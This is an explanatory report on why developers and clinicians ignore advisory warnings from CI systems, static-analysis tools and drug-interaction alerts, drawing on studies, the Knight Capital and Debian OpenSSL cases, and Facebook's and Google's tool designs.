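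Khatami and colleagues studied how maintainers responded to failures in 21 GitHub projects, chosen to be as varied as possible. Seventeen had failures to respond to. In 13, developers fixed at least some failures within a day, and in six they left some for a day or longer. In four, they ignored failures or gave up on the workflow altogether. The groups overlap because developers on the same project can respond differently to different failures.

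A delay of this kind can be deliberate. A maintainer of cpr, a C++ library for web requests, merged a change with the comment "The CI failures are expected and I will fix them soon", and later did. In komamitsu/fluency, a Java library, an automated dependency update broke the build, and the maintainer fixed it almost two months later. In run records, both failures would look the same as one that nobody had noticed, so the comments are needed to tell them apart. But 21 hand-picked projects cannot show how common each response is across GitHub.

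Newer tools may ignore old failures by design. According to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), Google's FlowAgent, an AI system that proposes repairs when a developer's change fails a test, skips tests that were already failing or are known to be flaky. This spares developers suggestions unrelated to their work, but it also means FlowAgent does not propose repairs for a test that stays broken, however many developers run into it.

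### Test, quality and security workflows

Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues used a language model to sort workflows by purpose. Of the workflows that only ran tests and had run at least three times, 48.6% had a failing streak, compared with 35.9% of those that only checked code quality, through static analysis or automated review. The researchers expected tests to fail more, because a test is supposed to fail when a change breaks something. Failing streaks were most common in workflows that combined four or more purposes, at 72.1%, and the difference held among files of similar size.

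Of the workflows that only scanned for security problems, such as vulnerabilities and leaked passwords, 63.5% never failed during the study, compared with 40.8% of all workflows. The researchers suggest that these workflows fail less because they inspect a project and report on it without building or running its code. A scan that can find a vulnerability and still finish successfully is an advisory check, even if nobody marked it as allowed to fail. For such a scan, a record without failures would show only that the scanner ran, not what it found or whether anyone read the report. This could also explain the low failure rate, but the study does not record findings, so it can't confirm this. Workflows that never failed had also run less often, with a median of 17 runs against 70 for the others, so they had fewer chances to fail.

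A workflow's purpose matters less for how long its failures last. When one failure streak was chosen at random from each workflow, workflows that only managed dependencies stayed broken for a median of 18.2 hours, compared with 6.1 hours for a pooled group that included testing, quality and security. Much of this gap comes from how workflows are triggered, because one that runs once a day cannot pass again until the next day, even if somebody fixes it in ten minutes. Among workflows triggered in the same way, the durations were about the same.

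We can learn little from these comparisons about checks that teams have deliberately made advisory. The study uses the overall result of each run, and GitHub can record a run as successful despite a failed job if the project has configured GitHub to continue after the failure. A team that made a troublesome security scan advisory would improve its record in the data without fixing anything. Gallaba and colleagues could see such failures because they examined individual jobs, but they did not compare tests, quality checks and security scans.

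### Jobs that succeed without doing their work

Neither of these large data sets can show which jobs wrongly reported success. Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Illusion of Success*, studied such "silent failures" at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. One job there reported that it had built and stored a new version of a program, but no new version existed. Another job, which ran tests, skipped faulty files because of how it reused earlier results.

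The logs of these jobs often contain no error, so the researchers instead looked for successful jobs that a developer had rerun without changing the code, assuming the developer had discovered a problem. Across 81 projects over six years, developers reran 11,808 of 106,678 successful jobs, or 11%.

Developers took a median of 6.9 hours to rerun a successful job, but only 11.4 minutes to rerun a failed one. Delays after successes varied widely, with 31.4% of the reruns coming within 15 minutes and 30.6% after more than two days. Engineers at TELUS explained that developers quickly notice when a new version they are waiting for doesn't appear, while other faults are discovered late or need another team to diagnose them.

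The 11% measures silent failures only indirectly. A developer may rerun a successful job to reinstall the same version, refresh a report or check whether a test is flaky. The strongest predictor of a rerun was how many of the developer's last five jobs were reruns, which suggests that habit plays a part, although the developer could also have been working on something unreliable. The measure also misses silent failures that nobody discovers, since these lead to no rerun, and they are the ones that mislead a team most.

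To find the causes of these failures, the researchers read 92 public reports in GitLab's issue tracker. The most common were errors in saving or retrieving files that later jobs needed (26 reports) and errors in the cached data that CI systems reuse to save time (21). Another 17 involved ignored exit codes. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, and any code other than zero signals a failure. A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so if it runs the tests and then copies a log file, a successful copy can hide a failed test. Developers can prevent this by adding `set -e`, which makes the script stop when a command fails.

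Seven of the reports were about security scans that failed while the job showed success, and three were about ignored test failures. One user described a licence-scanning job that "succeeds, but actually fails silently without reporting anything". The reports came from a search for complaints in one product's issue tracker, so the counts show which faults occur but not how often.

In the TELUS data, the odds of a rerun after a success were 89% higher for testing jobs and 49% higher for static analysis than for jobs that deployed software. They were 25% lower for security scans of software images, the packaged copies that run on servers. The scans may have worked more reliably, or fewer developers may have looked closely enough at a scan marked as successful to find out that it had not run properly. The rerun data can't distinguish these explanations, because a rerun depends on someone suspecting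 a problem.

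## Why are warnings ignored, and is ignoring them a mistake?

Developers mostly ignore warnings because checking them takes time and many checks turn up nothing worth fixing. Ignoring any one warning is often reasonable. Ignoring warnings becomes a mistake when the harm from a rare fault outweighs the time saved by skipping all the fruitless checks, and it is harder to defend when that harm falls on someone else.

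The broadest evidence on developers' own reasons comes from *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016). They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to complete a survey about static analysis, and 375 did. Each developer could rank up to five complaints from a list of 15. A complaint earned one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third, and so on.

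The top complaint was that the wrong checks were on by default. Rules about variable names and spelling mistakes in comments annoyed developers even when the tool was right. Badly written messages came second, followed by false positives, slow analysis and a lack of suggested fixes. "Misses too many issues" came second from last.

### How many alarms are true

A check can give the right answer on most changes and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. The share of its alarms that are true depends on the share of changes that are faulty (p), the share of faults the check catches (d), and the share of sound changes on which it raises a false alarm (f):

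share of alarms that are true = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes and 2% of them, or 20, are faulty. A check that catches 80% of faults flags 16 of the 20. If it also flags 10% of the 980 sound changes, it raises 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, would then be true, and a developer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about six times out of seven.

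Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of sound changes would raise it to about 62%, because the check would then produce about 10 false alarms instead of 98. The share also depends on how many changes are faulty. If 10% were, the original check would be right in 80 of 170 alarms, or 47%, so a tool that is useful on risky new code can produce mostly false alarms on mature code.

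Christakis and Bird also asked developers what share of a tool's warnings they would tolerate being false. Ninety percent would accept 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. In the example, 38% of even the improved check's alarms are false, well above what most of them would accept. To reach 15%, the check could raise false alarms on only about three of the 980 sound changes.

Warnings from real tools can be mostly false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes warnings from BkCheck, a tool that the Chinese technology company Tencent built for its own code. Reviewers examined warnings reported between September 2024 and June 2025. After filtering, the data contained 328 false positives and 105 real bugs, so 76% of the remaining warnings were false, though the filtering may have changed the proportion.

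False alarms don't fully explain why developers ignore warnings. Facebook found that developers responded very differently to the same tool in two settings with the same false-positive rate. Microsoft's developers were almost evenly split when Christakis and Bird asked them to choose, with 49.3% preferring fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real problems and 50.7% preferring to find more real problems. This split seems inconsistent with the low ranking of "misses too many issues", but developers may have ranked it low because they see every false alarm and rarely learn that a tool missed something.

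### Flaky tests and habituation

Flaky tests create the same problem in automated testing. Habchi, Haben and colleagues, in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, cite reports that about 16% of Google's tests show some flakiness and that 84% of changes from passing to failing involve a flaky test. The other 16% of new failures come from tests with no known flakiness, close to the 14% in the example. The share of genuine failures is probably higher, because flaky tests can also fail due to real bugs. Google spends between 2% and 16% of its testing budget on rerunning flaky tests.

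A few flaky tests can make a red result unreliable. If a project has 20 flaky tests that each fail 2% of the time when the code is correct, about a third of test runs will include at least one false failure, assuming the tests fail independently. Habchi and colleagues cite research at Microsoft that found the same effect, with a small number of flaky tests causing many failed builds. Similarly, statistical noise can change an AI model's safety scores when the model has not changed.

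Habchi and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners with 6 to 35 years of experience and concluded that flaky tests waste time, disrupt CI and lead to worse testing and lower-quality products. They describe developers who stop trusting the tests, ignore failures and merge changes that contain real faults. Teams can also blame a flaky test when the product itself behaves inconsistently, and so miss a fault that users will encounter. Interviews with 14 volunteers can explain how trust breaks down, but not how often it happens.

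Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's tendency to stop responding to an alarm after many false ones. Some people may have learned that the alarm is usually wrong and given it less weight. Others may have become habituated, meaning that they no longer notice the alarm because they see it every day. Making the alarm more reliable should win back the first group but may not reach the second.

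Most of the direct evidence here concerns web users. Browsers show a warning when they cannot confirm a website's identity from its certificate, a kind of digital ID. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) summarises a survey of more than 400 users by Sunshine and colleagues, which found that a majority ignored these warnings in a wide variety of conditions. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that repeatedly seeing the warnings when there was no real threat had trained people to ignore them.

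A survey cannot show whether people ignore warnings out of reasoned distrust or habituation, and software developers may behave differently from web users. The repeated build failures on Travis CI are consistent with either explanation. The BOUT-dev reviewer who had not looked at a job's results "in years" seems closer to habituation, but that is one person, who may have decided early on that the results were useless.

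### Effort, unclear messages, ownership and backlogs

False alarms matter mainly because each one takes time to check. If checking an alarm takes half an hour, the team in the example spends 57 hours on 114 alarms to find 16 faults, or about 3.6 hours per fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces that to about 48 minutes.

Huang and colleagues estimate that developers on the Apache projects take a median of four hours to work out whether a build failure is related to their own change. This is elapsed time, and the effort is probably much less. Fixing a fault may require changing only a little code, as the Coverity fixes showed, but even a small change can need a lot of thought and testing.

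Microsoft's developers seemed more willing to wait for an analysis than to sort through false positives. About three-quarters wanted results within a few minutes at most, but 57% said they would accept a slower analysis if it produced fewer false positives.

Unclear messages add to the effort, because a developer has to work out what a warning means before judging whether it is right. Christakis and Bird suggest that people who don't understand how a tool works may treat any slightly confusing warning as false, as Coverity's designers had also observed. If so, some complaints about false positives are really about unclear messages, and the tool could be more accurate than it seems.

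There is less evidence on whether warnings go unread because nobody is responsible for them. Only 9% of the developers in the Microsoft survey had used static analysis and then stopped. Of these, 24% said their team no longer required it, and 18% had moved to a team or company that did not use it. These two groups total only about 14 people, but their answers suggest that team policy can matter as much as a developer's opinion of the tool. GitHub's limited notifications about failing scheduled workflows also suggest this.

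The person responsible for a warning may not bear the consequences of ignoring it. Christakis and Bird classified 256 urgent incidents in 17 Microsoft services and attributed 65% to reliability errors. Yet the developers they surveyed ranked reliability only ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted tools to detect. In meetings about the incidents, the researchers heard remarks such as "if developers don't feel pain, they often don't care". Developers may also have ranked reliability low because they doubted the tools, as only 30% thought static analysis could have caught the reliability errors they had met.

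A backlog can hide new warnings even from developers who want to read them. If a project has 2,000 old warnings and a change adds two, a developer reading the full list has to find those two among 2,002. In the survey, 72% of developers either used a tool that could analyse a single change or said this would be important in choosing one. This is only indirect evidence that backlogs matter, because analysing a single change is also faster, and developers may have valued it for that reason.

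### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that web users are rational to reject most security advice. The benefit of a piece of advice is the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Following it takes effort from everybody, every day, including the large majority whom no attacker would have harmed. The advice is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs that effort.

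In one of his examples, an attack affects 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up the damage. The average loss is then six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow every day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case.

Certificate warnings were an extreme case. Fraudulent sites almost never used certificates, so nearly all the warnings were for legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm, and he treated the false-positive rate as roughly 100%. In the formula, p was close to zero, so almost all the alarms would have been false even if the check caught every attack.

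Herley accepted that much security advice, perhaps most, brings some benefit, and that certificates are still needed. He objected that people who give advice consider the worst possible harm but count the effort of following the advice as zero. He also admitted that nobody knew how often many kinds of attack succeed, which makes it equally hard to show that the advice is worth following or that ignoring it is right.

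The same reasoning works for a developer with a list of warnings. In the earlier example, each fault took about 3.6 hours of checking to find. Leaving aside repair time, the team should ignore the check if the average missed fault does less harm than losing 3.6 hours of work, and use the check if it does more.

But a developer's position differs from a web user's. Herley notes that banks usually reimburse customers who lose money to online fraud, so users who ignore security advice have little to lose. He also adds up the effort and losses of the whole population to show that the advice is not worth following overall. A developer who ignores a warning saves some of their own time, while customers, colleagues or the employer bear the consequences of a fault. Ignoring a warning can therefore be reasonable for the developer but bad for the group as a whole.

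The other difference is the size of the possible loss. Average harm is a good guide when each victim loses ten hours, but a poor one when a single fault can ruin a company, because most teams will never have seen such a fault and will leave it out of their estimate.

Ignoring a tool's warnings also does less harm if the tool finds few of the faults that matter. Habib and Pradel, in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), tested static-analysis tools on known bugs. The tools missed the large majority of them, 95.5% according to a summary by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023). Habib and Pradel found that variants of the existing checks could have caught some of the missed bugs, but others depended on what the program was supposed to do and matched no general pattern.

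If the check in the example caught 4.5% of faults instead of 80%, it would find about one of the 20 faulty changes, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true. Even if it raised false alarms on only 1% of sound changes, about 8% of its alarms would be true. The comparison is loose because Habib and Pradel used a collection of bugs, not a stream of changes.

Other studies have found higher detection rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that findings conflict and depend on which bugs researchers choose and how they count a detection. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* ran six tools on 27 C projects containing 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining tools cut this to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points.

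*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) found that the best static tool, CodeQL, detected 31 of 112 known bugs. The best fuzzer, which runs software on many generated inputs to try to make it fail, found 37. Five static tools together produced 44,332 reports, yet most of the functions that contained security bugs received no warning.

In two industrial case studies of Java tools, Wimmer and Schwalb estimate that a tool needs to detect only three or four faults that would otherwise reach customers to pay for itself. However, they found no such fault that the tools could have detected.

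These results make it less likely that running a tool over a whole code base will be worthwhile, and they make a clean result weak evidence that code is safe. They are a weaker reason to ignore a particular warning. The developer needs to know how likely that warning is to be true and how much harm the fault could do, and the number of other bugs the tool missed doesn't directly affect either. Collections of known bugs may also understate what the tools achieve, because of the survivor effect that Google's engineers described.

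### Knight Capital and Debian

Ignoring messages was very expensive for Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, Knight began installing new code on its order-routing servers on 27 July 2012. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

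On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of Knight staff. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed purchases and sales without retesting Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

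Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that including the e-mails in the firm's monitoring or having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

In hindsight, paying somebody $100,000 a year to read these messages would have covered its cost by preventing one such loss in 4,600 years. But Knight could not have known in advance which messages mattered. If it had needed 100 such people to cover every similar stream of messages, they would have had to prevent one such loss every 46 years, which makes hiring them much less clearly worthwhile.

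Even a careful reader might not have recognized the e-mails as warnings. "Power Peg disabled" could have sounded reassuring to anyone who knew that the firm no longer used the function. The message did not identify the faulty server and contained no instructions.

Senior staff had another warning when the market opened and they saw unusually large holdings building up in one account. The monitoring tool did not display the account's $2 million limit, and it could not stop orders. Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem without understanding it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which triggered the old function on those as well.

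In Debian, a widely used version of Linux, a developer caused harm by acting on a warning. The warning concerned OpenSSL, a library that programs use for encryption, which relies on random numbers to create keys that attackers cannot guess. Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) records that a user reported the problem in Debian's copy on 19 April 2006. Valgrind, a tool that observes running programs, had warned that OpenSSL's random number generator used uninitialised memory, which is memory whose contents the program has not yet set.

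Debian's OpenSSL maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, traced the warnings to the same line of code in two places. *The perils of security tools*, a mailing-list discussion held after the fault became known, quotes his message proposing to remove both. He wrote, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", and asked the OpenSSL developers for their opinion.

Accounts of the reply differ. Andres P (2010) reports that an OpenSSL developer supported the change as a way to stop Valgrind's warnings, but Lombard writes that the OpenSSL team approved it only for debugging. Roeckx made the change, and Debian closed the report on 14 May 2006, less than four weeks after it arrived.

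Debian's maintainers removed two lines from OpenSSL's random number generator in response to Valgrind warnings. One line was harmless to remove. It mixed in leftover memory as a small extra source of randomness, which triggered the warning. The other line added the real random data, and without it the generator had almost no unpredictable input. An OpenSSL developer quoted in *The perils of security tools* pointed out that OpenSSL already had a setting to remove the code that triggered such warnings, and that Debian's maintainers had not understood the problem before fixing it.

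The fault remained for two years. On 13 May 2008, Weimer (2008) announced in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* that Luciano Bello had discovered it. The fault made the keys depend mainly on the process ID, a number between 1 and 32,767 that the operating system gives to a running program. In *bad debian openssl and -rand option*, emaxx-debian (2008) quotes a message by Roeckx that lists the few other things that could vary. On one type of computer, only about 65,000 keys of each kind were possible, so an attacker could generate them all in advance. CERT, a computer-security organisation, warned that attackers might be able to log in to affected systems. Debian's later version of the code (Debian, 2010) disables only the harmless line.

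Roeckx did much of what Knight failed to do. He read the warning, took responsibility for it, asked the people who had written the code, and acted within a month. Ignoring the warning would have been safer, since it pointed to nothing harmful. Yet a study that measured fix rates by matching warnings to code changes would have counted his change as a prompt, successful fix.

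## Which design choices get an advisory warning acted on?

Developers act most often on advisory warnings that reach them while they are still working on the code, concern their own change and are nearly always right. Facebook and Google learned this by showing developers similar warnings in several ways, some of which failed badly. Neither company ran a controlled experiment, so it is hard to tell how much each choice contributed. Hospitals have tried some of the same ideas on alerts doctors see when prescribing drugs, with more modest results.

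### Facebook's Infer

Infer is a static-analysis tool that Facebook runs on its mobile apps and much of its server code. It looks for faults such as null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use data that is not there, and it can trace them through several functions and files. Facebook's team also reported 15 faults to OpenSSL, the encryption library in the Debian case, and its developers fixed all of them. Infer's explanation of one of these faults had 61 steps.

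At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on the entire codebase of its Android app. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false, yet developers acted on almost none of them.

The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review. The analysis and its false-positive rate stayed the same, but the fix rate rose to more than 70%. A report counted as fixed if it disappeared after the developer updated the change. Warnings in old code often disappear for unrelated reasons, but that is less likely during the short time a change spends in review.

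One of the two explanations Facebook's developers gave was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a report about unrelated code has to put the current problem aside, work out how the other code behaves, and then return to the original problem. During review, developers are already thinking about the change, so a comment on it takes little extra attention. This works only if the analysis is fast. Infer takes about 15 minutes on an average change, but a run over a whole app can take more than an hour, which may be too late for the review.

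The other explanation was relevance, since a comment on a new change goes to its author, who very probably caused the fault. The person who caused an old fault may have left the company, and a developer who knows the code may now be working on something else.

The jump is too large to be chance, but moving Infer into code review changed more than the timing. The nightly reports covered code that had already been reviewed and tested, so the survivor effect may have left mostly less serious faults. Colleagues could also see the new comments, and an author may be reluctant to ignore a warning in front of a reviewer. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects from the two that developers described. Facebook could have separated some of them by sending a random half of the new reports to the code's authors a few days late.

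The kind of fault also made a difference. Infer's check for data races had a fix rate of roughly 50%. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. Developers still valued the check because data races are hard to find by other means. A check with a lower fix rate can be worth more than one with a higher rate if it catches more serious faults.

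Warnings about existing faults can also get acted on if someone is assigned to read them. Facebook's Zoncolan tool searches the company's server code for security faults. Its most reliable checks comment directly on a proposed change. Less certain results go to the security engineer on duty, and the rest go into a master list that security engineers search when they review a project. Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe faults in proposed changes and 122 through the master list. Facebook says close to 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action, but for an item on the master list, "action" can mean only that a security engineer opened a task for the team that owned the code.

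### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google had tried something similar with FindBugs, the Java tool from several of the fix-rate studies. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts. Starting in 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few developers looked at them because the dashboard was outside their usual work and separating new issues from old ones was distracting.

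A small team then read the new results each night and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers also spent a week on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746, and fixed 640, or 16% of the warnings they reviewed and 7% of the total. They confirmed that many of the warnings pointed to real bugs, but a significant share of those bugs were not important enough to fix. Sorting warnings by hand also took too much work to continue at Google's scale.

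In Google's third attempt, FindBugs posted its results as comments in code review, as Infer later did at Facebook. Developers received warnings about their own changes while they were still working on them. But the tool produced too many comments they did not find useful, and it sometimes labelled old warnings as new. Comments could also arrive late because the system could not keep up with the volume of changes. Developers lost confidence in the tool, and Google dropped the comments when it replaced its review software in 2011. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014 only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs themselves, and 20 of them did so just once.

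These failures narrow down the explanation for Infer's success. Facebook's nightly reports had named owners and a low false-positive rate, but developers ignored them. Google's FindBugs comments appeared in code review, but developers stopped trusting them. A warning therefore seems to need both good timing and reliability.

### Google's Tricorder

Google's next system, Tricorder, runs many analysis tools on every proposed change and shows the results in code review. Developers across the company can write checks for it. By January 2018, it was analysing about 50,000 review changes a day.

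At Google, a new check must produce warnings that any engineer can understand and that make clear how to fix the problem. The problem must significantly affect code quality, and fewer than 10% of the warnings can be effective false positives. One of Google's engineers chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though other companies use a similar one. Before launching a check, its developers run it on existing code and examine a sample of the results by hand.

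After launch, Google measures how developers react by counting clicks. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on a warning, the author of the change can click "Apply fix" to accept a correction that the tool suggests, and either can click "Not useful". Google then calculates:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

If the rate reaches 10%, Google puts the check on probation and its authors must show progress. Above 25%, Google may turn the check off immediately, although it usually works with the authors instead. A developer who clicks "Not useful" can also report the problem to the authors directly.

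One check, for errors in Java documentation comments, began 2014 on probation. Its author brought the rate of not-useful clicks below 10%, but in the 24th week of the year a new bug in the check sent it up sharply. The author found the cause from the click records and bug reports, and a corrected version came out in the 33rd week. Without a button for reporting unhelpful warnings, developers might have quietly learned to skip them, and the author might never have known why.

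The not-useful rate leaves out developers who ignore a warning without clicking anything. If developers see 1,000 warnings, click "Please fix" on 95 and "Not useful" on 5, and do nothing about the other 900, the not-useful rate is 5%. That is well within Google's limit, but by Google's own definition at least 90% of the warnings were effective false positives. A gap this large could also occur in practice. In Sadowski and colleagues' data, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 results a day, and developers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. Tricorder hid most of these results because they concerned lines that the author had not changed, and Google could not measure how many of the others anyone read.

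Clicks also miss many fixes, because authors often correct a fault before the reviewer sees it or correct it in their own editor. A low not-useful rate is good evidence that few developers find a check annoying, but not good evidence that developers fix most of its warnings.

The number of faults left in the code is better evidence. After Tricorder began showing a check for one redundant operation in C++, the number of instances across Google's code base fell sharply as developers stopped writing new ones and removed old ones. For several other checks, the number fell or, typically when the fault needed a more complicated fix, just stopped rising.

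Reviewers are probably part of the reason developers act on these warnings. They can see whether the author has ignored a warning, and they can hold up the change until the author responds. Google did not test how developers would treat the same warnings if reviewers could not see them.

It also did not test the suggested fixes separately. In January 2018, code authors applied about 3,000 of them a day. Four years earlier, the number of times people opened a suggested fix from one popular tool had closely followed the number of "Please fix" clicks, but far fewer people clicked to apply the fix. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that many code authors opened the fix to understand the problem and then corrected the code themselves. If so, suggested fixes are useful partly as explanations.

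Google surveyed developers who had recently hit a compiler error and others who had received a patch for the same problem in code already checked in to the shared codebase. Developers judged 74% of the issues found at compile time to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in checked-in code. They considered 6% of the compile-time issues critical and none of those in checked-in code.

Google's engineers attribute the gap to the survivor effect. This supports reporting problems early, when more of the warnings matter. But the survey measured opinions, and developers may see a fault as more serious when it has just stopped their build. The survey also compared patches with blocking errors, so it provides little evidence about how advisory compiler warnings would have done. Google found that developers ignored those warnings, and it turned many of them into errors.

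### New warnings and clear messages

Infer and Tricorder both mainly show developers new problems, but they identify them differently. Infer analyses the code before and after a change and reports only the problems the change introduced. To match old and new reports, it gives each one an identifier based on the type of fault and the parts of the message that do not depend on the fault's location, so an old fault keeps its identifier when a developer moves the file. Matching by line number would not work, because adding one line at the top of a file moves everything below it.

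Tricorder follows a simpler rule and shows most warnings only if they fall on lines the author changed. This can miss faults that a change causes elsewhere. For example, if a developer deletes the only code that uses a variable, the variable becomes unused even though the line that declares it has not changed. Tricorder makes an exception for that check.

Neither Google nor Facebook compared developers who saw only new warnings with developers who saw all of them. The evidence for hiding old warnings is mostly that showing them went badly on Google's dashboard and in its early review comments. Hiding old warnings also leaves existing faults in place, so Facebook still runs Infer on the whole code base to track those faults and sets aside periods for fixing them.

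Google has clearer evidence that wording matters. For one of Tricorder's checks, 75% of all the bug reports came from developers who had misread the message, and rewriting it or linking to an explanation solved the problem. Another check warned developers who passed too many values to a function that fills in a template. The function accepted only `%s` as a placeholder, but developers often used others. About once a week, somebody reported that the check had miscounted, and each time the check was right. Changing the message to say that only `%s` works stopped the complaints, without any change to the analysis.

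Umann and Porkoláb tested messages more formally in *Confirming the Impact of Warning Message Quality in the Clang Static Analyzer* (2026). Clang is a widely used C and C++ compiler, and its analyser explains each fault as a series of steps through the code. The researchers wrote two or three versions of a fault report for each of five short programs, 13 in total. They showed each participant one randomly chosen version per program and asked them to score each step from 1 to 4. They collected 64 responses from people in ten countries, recruited at the telecommunications company Ericsson and at C++ meetups in Hungary.

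The researchers compared versions by subtracting 2.5, the middle of the scale, from each score and adding up the results. In one pair, the better version had a median total of 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, a large and statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Reports did worse when they included steps through functions unrelated to the fault or left out functions related to it. Readers sometimes preferred a one-line summary of a low-level function to a walk through its steps.

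The scoring method favours long reports. A report with two steps that each score a perfect 4 gets a total of 3, while one with ten steps that each score 3 gets 5, although a busy developer might well prefer the shorter report. More importantly, the study measured how useful people found each explanation, not whether they fixed the fault. It shows that readers notice the difference between good and bad messages, which is a necessary step towards fixing more faults.

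### Severity levels in hospital alerts

Better evidence on severity labels comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact dangerously with the patient's other medicines, the software shows an alert. Doctors can override most of these alerts, and at many hospitals they override nearly all of them.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) studied whether doctors comply more when the system sorts alerts by severity, in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the system sorted them and 34% where it did not, according to a summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

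The most severe alert was probably not advisory, so this result may not show that labels work. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes the tiered system that the same Boston hospital group used in its clinics. The software blocked clinicians from ordering the most dangerous drug combinations, so acceptance of those alerts was 100% by design. Clinicians could override a middle-level alert by giving a reason. The lowest-level alerts appeared as text on the ordering screen and needed no response.

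Over one year at 31 clinics, the software produced 16,603 alerts. Of these, 73 were at the highest level and 3,770 at the middle level, of which clinicians accepted 46%. The remaining 77% did not interrupt anyone. The study had no comparison group, but it shows how tiers can greatly reduce interruptions without removing information.

One of the group's hospitals, Brigham and Women's, gave up this arrangement in May 2015, when it replaced its own software with a commercial system. Every interaction alert now interrupted the doctor, and the levels differed only in colour, icon and label. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before and after the switch. Interruptions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, mainly because doctors could now override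 them. Acceptance of middle-level alerts, which doctors could override in both systems, fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

The new system's larger list of interactions does not explain the whole fall. Doctors accepted 29.6% of alerts about taking citalopram, an antidepressant, with omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, before the switch and 8.9% after it. The old software showed an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, while the new one showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders and had already done most of the work. The new software also let doctors dismiss the whole batch with one click and did not require reasons. This is roughly the reverse of what happened at Facebook, and the evidence has the same weakness, because several design choices changed at once.

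In March 2016, the hospital stopped showing the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked for them. Interruptions from interaction alerts fell by half, but acceptance recovered only slightly, from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle level. Wright and colleagues suggest that doctors who have stopped trusting a system may not regain that trust when it interrupts them less, though they could not test this.

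A second hospital got a similar result. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a medical centre in Baltimore that switched off all but its severe interaction alerts. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 in five months. The acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175.

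The higher rate may not reflect a change in doctors' behaviour, because the researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the overall rate would still have been 2.1% before the alerts were changed and 3.9% afterwards. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell.

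Google, by contrast, removed all severity ratings from Tricorder's results. It tried to show only warnings that mattered and made doubtful checks optional. Like the old Boston system, Tricorder still interrupted people only for problems that somebody had judged important. The commercial system kept the severity labels but interrupted doctors for every warning.

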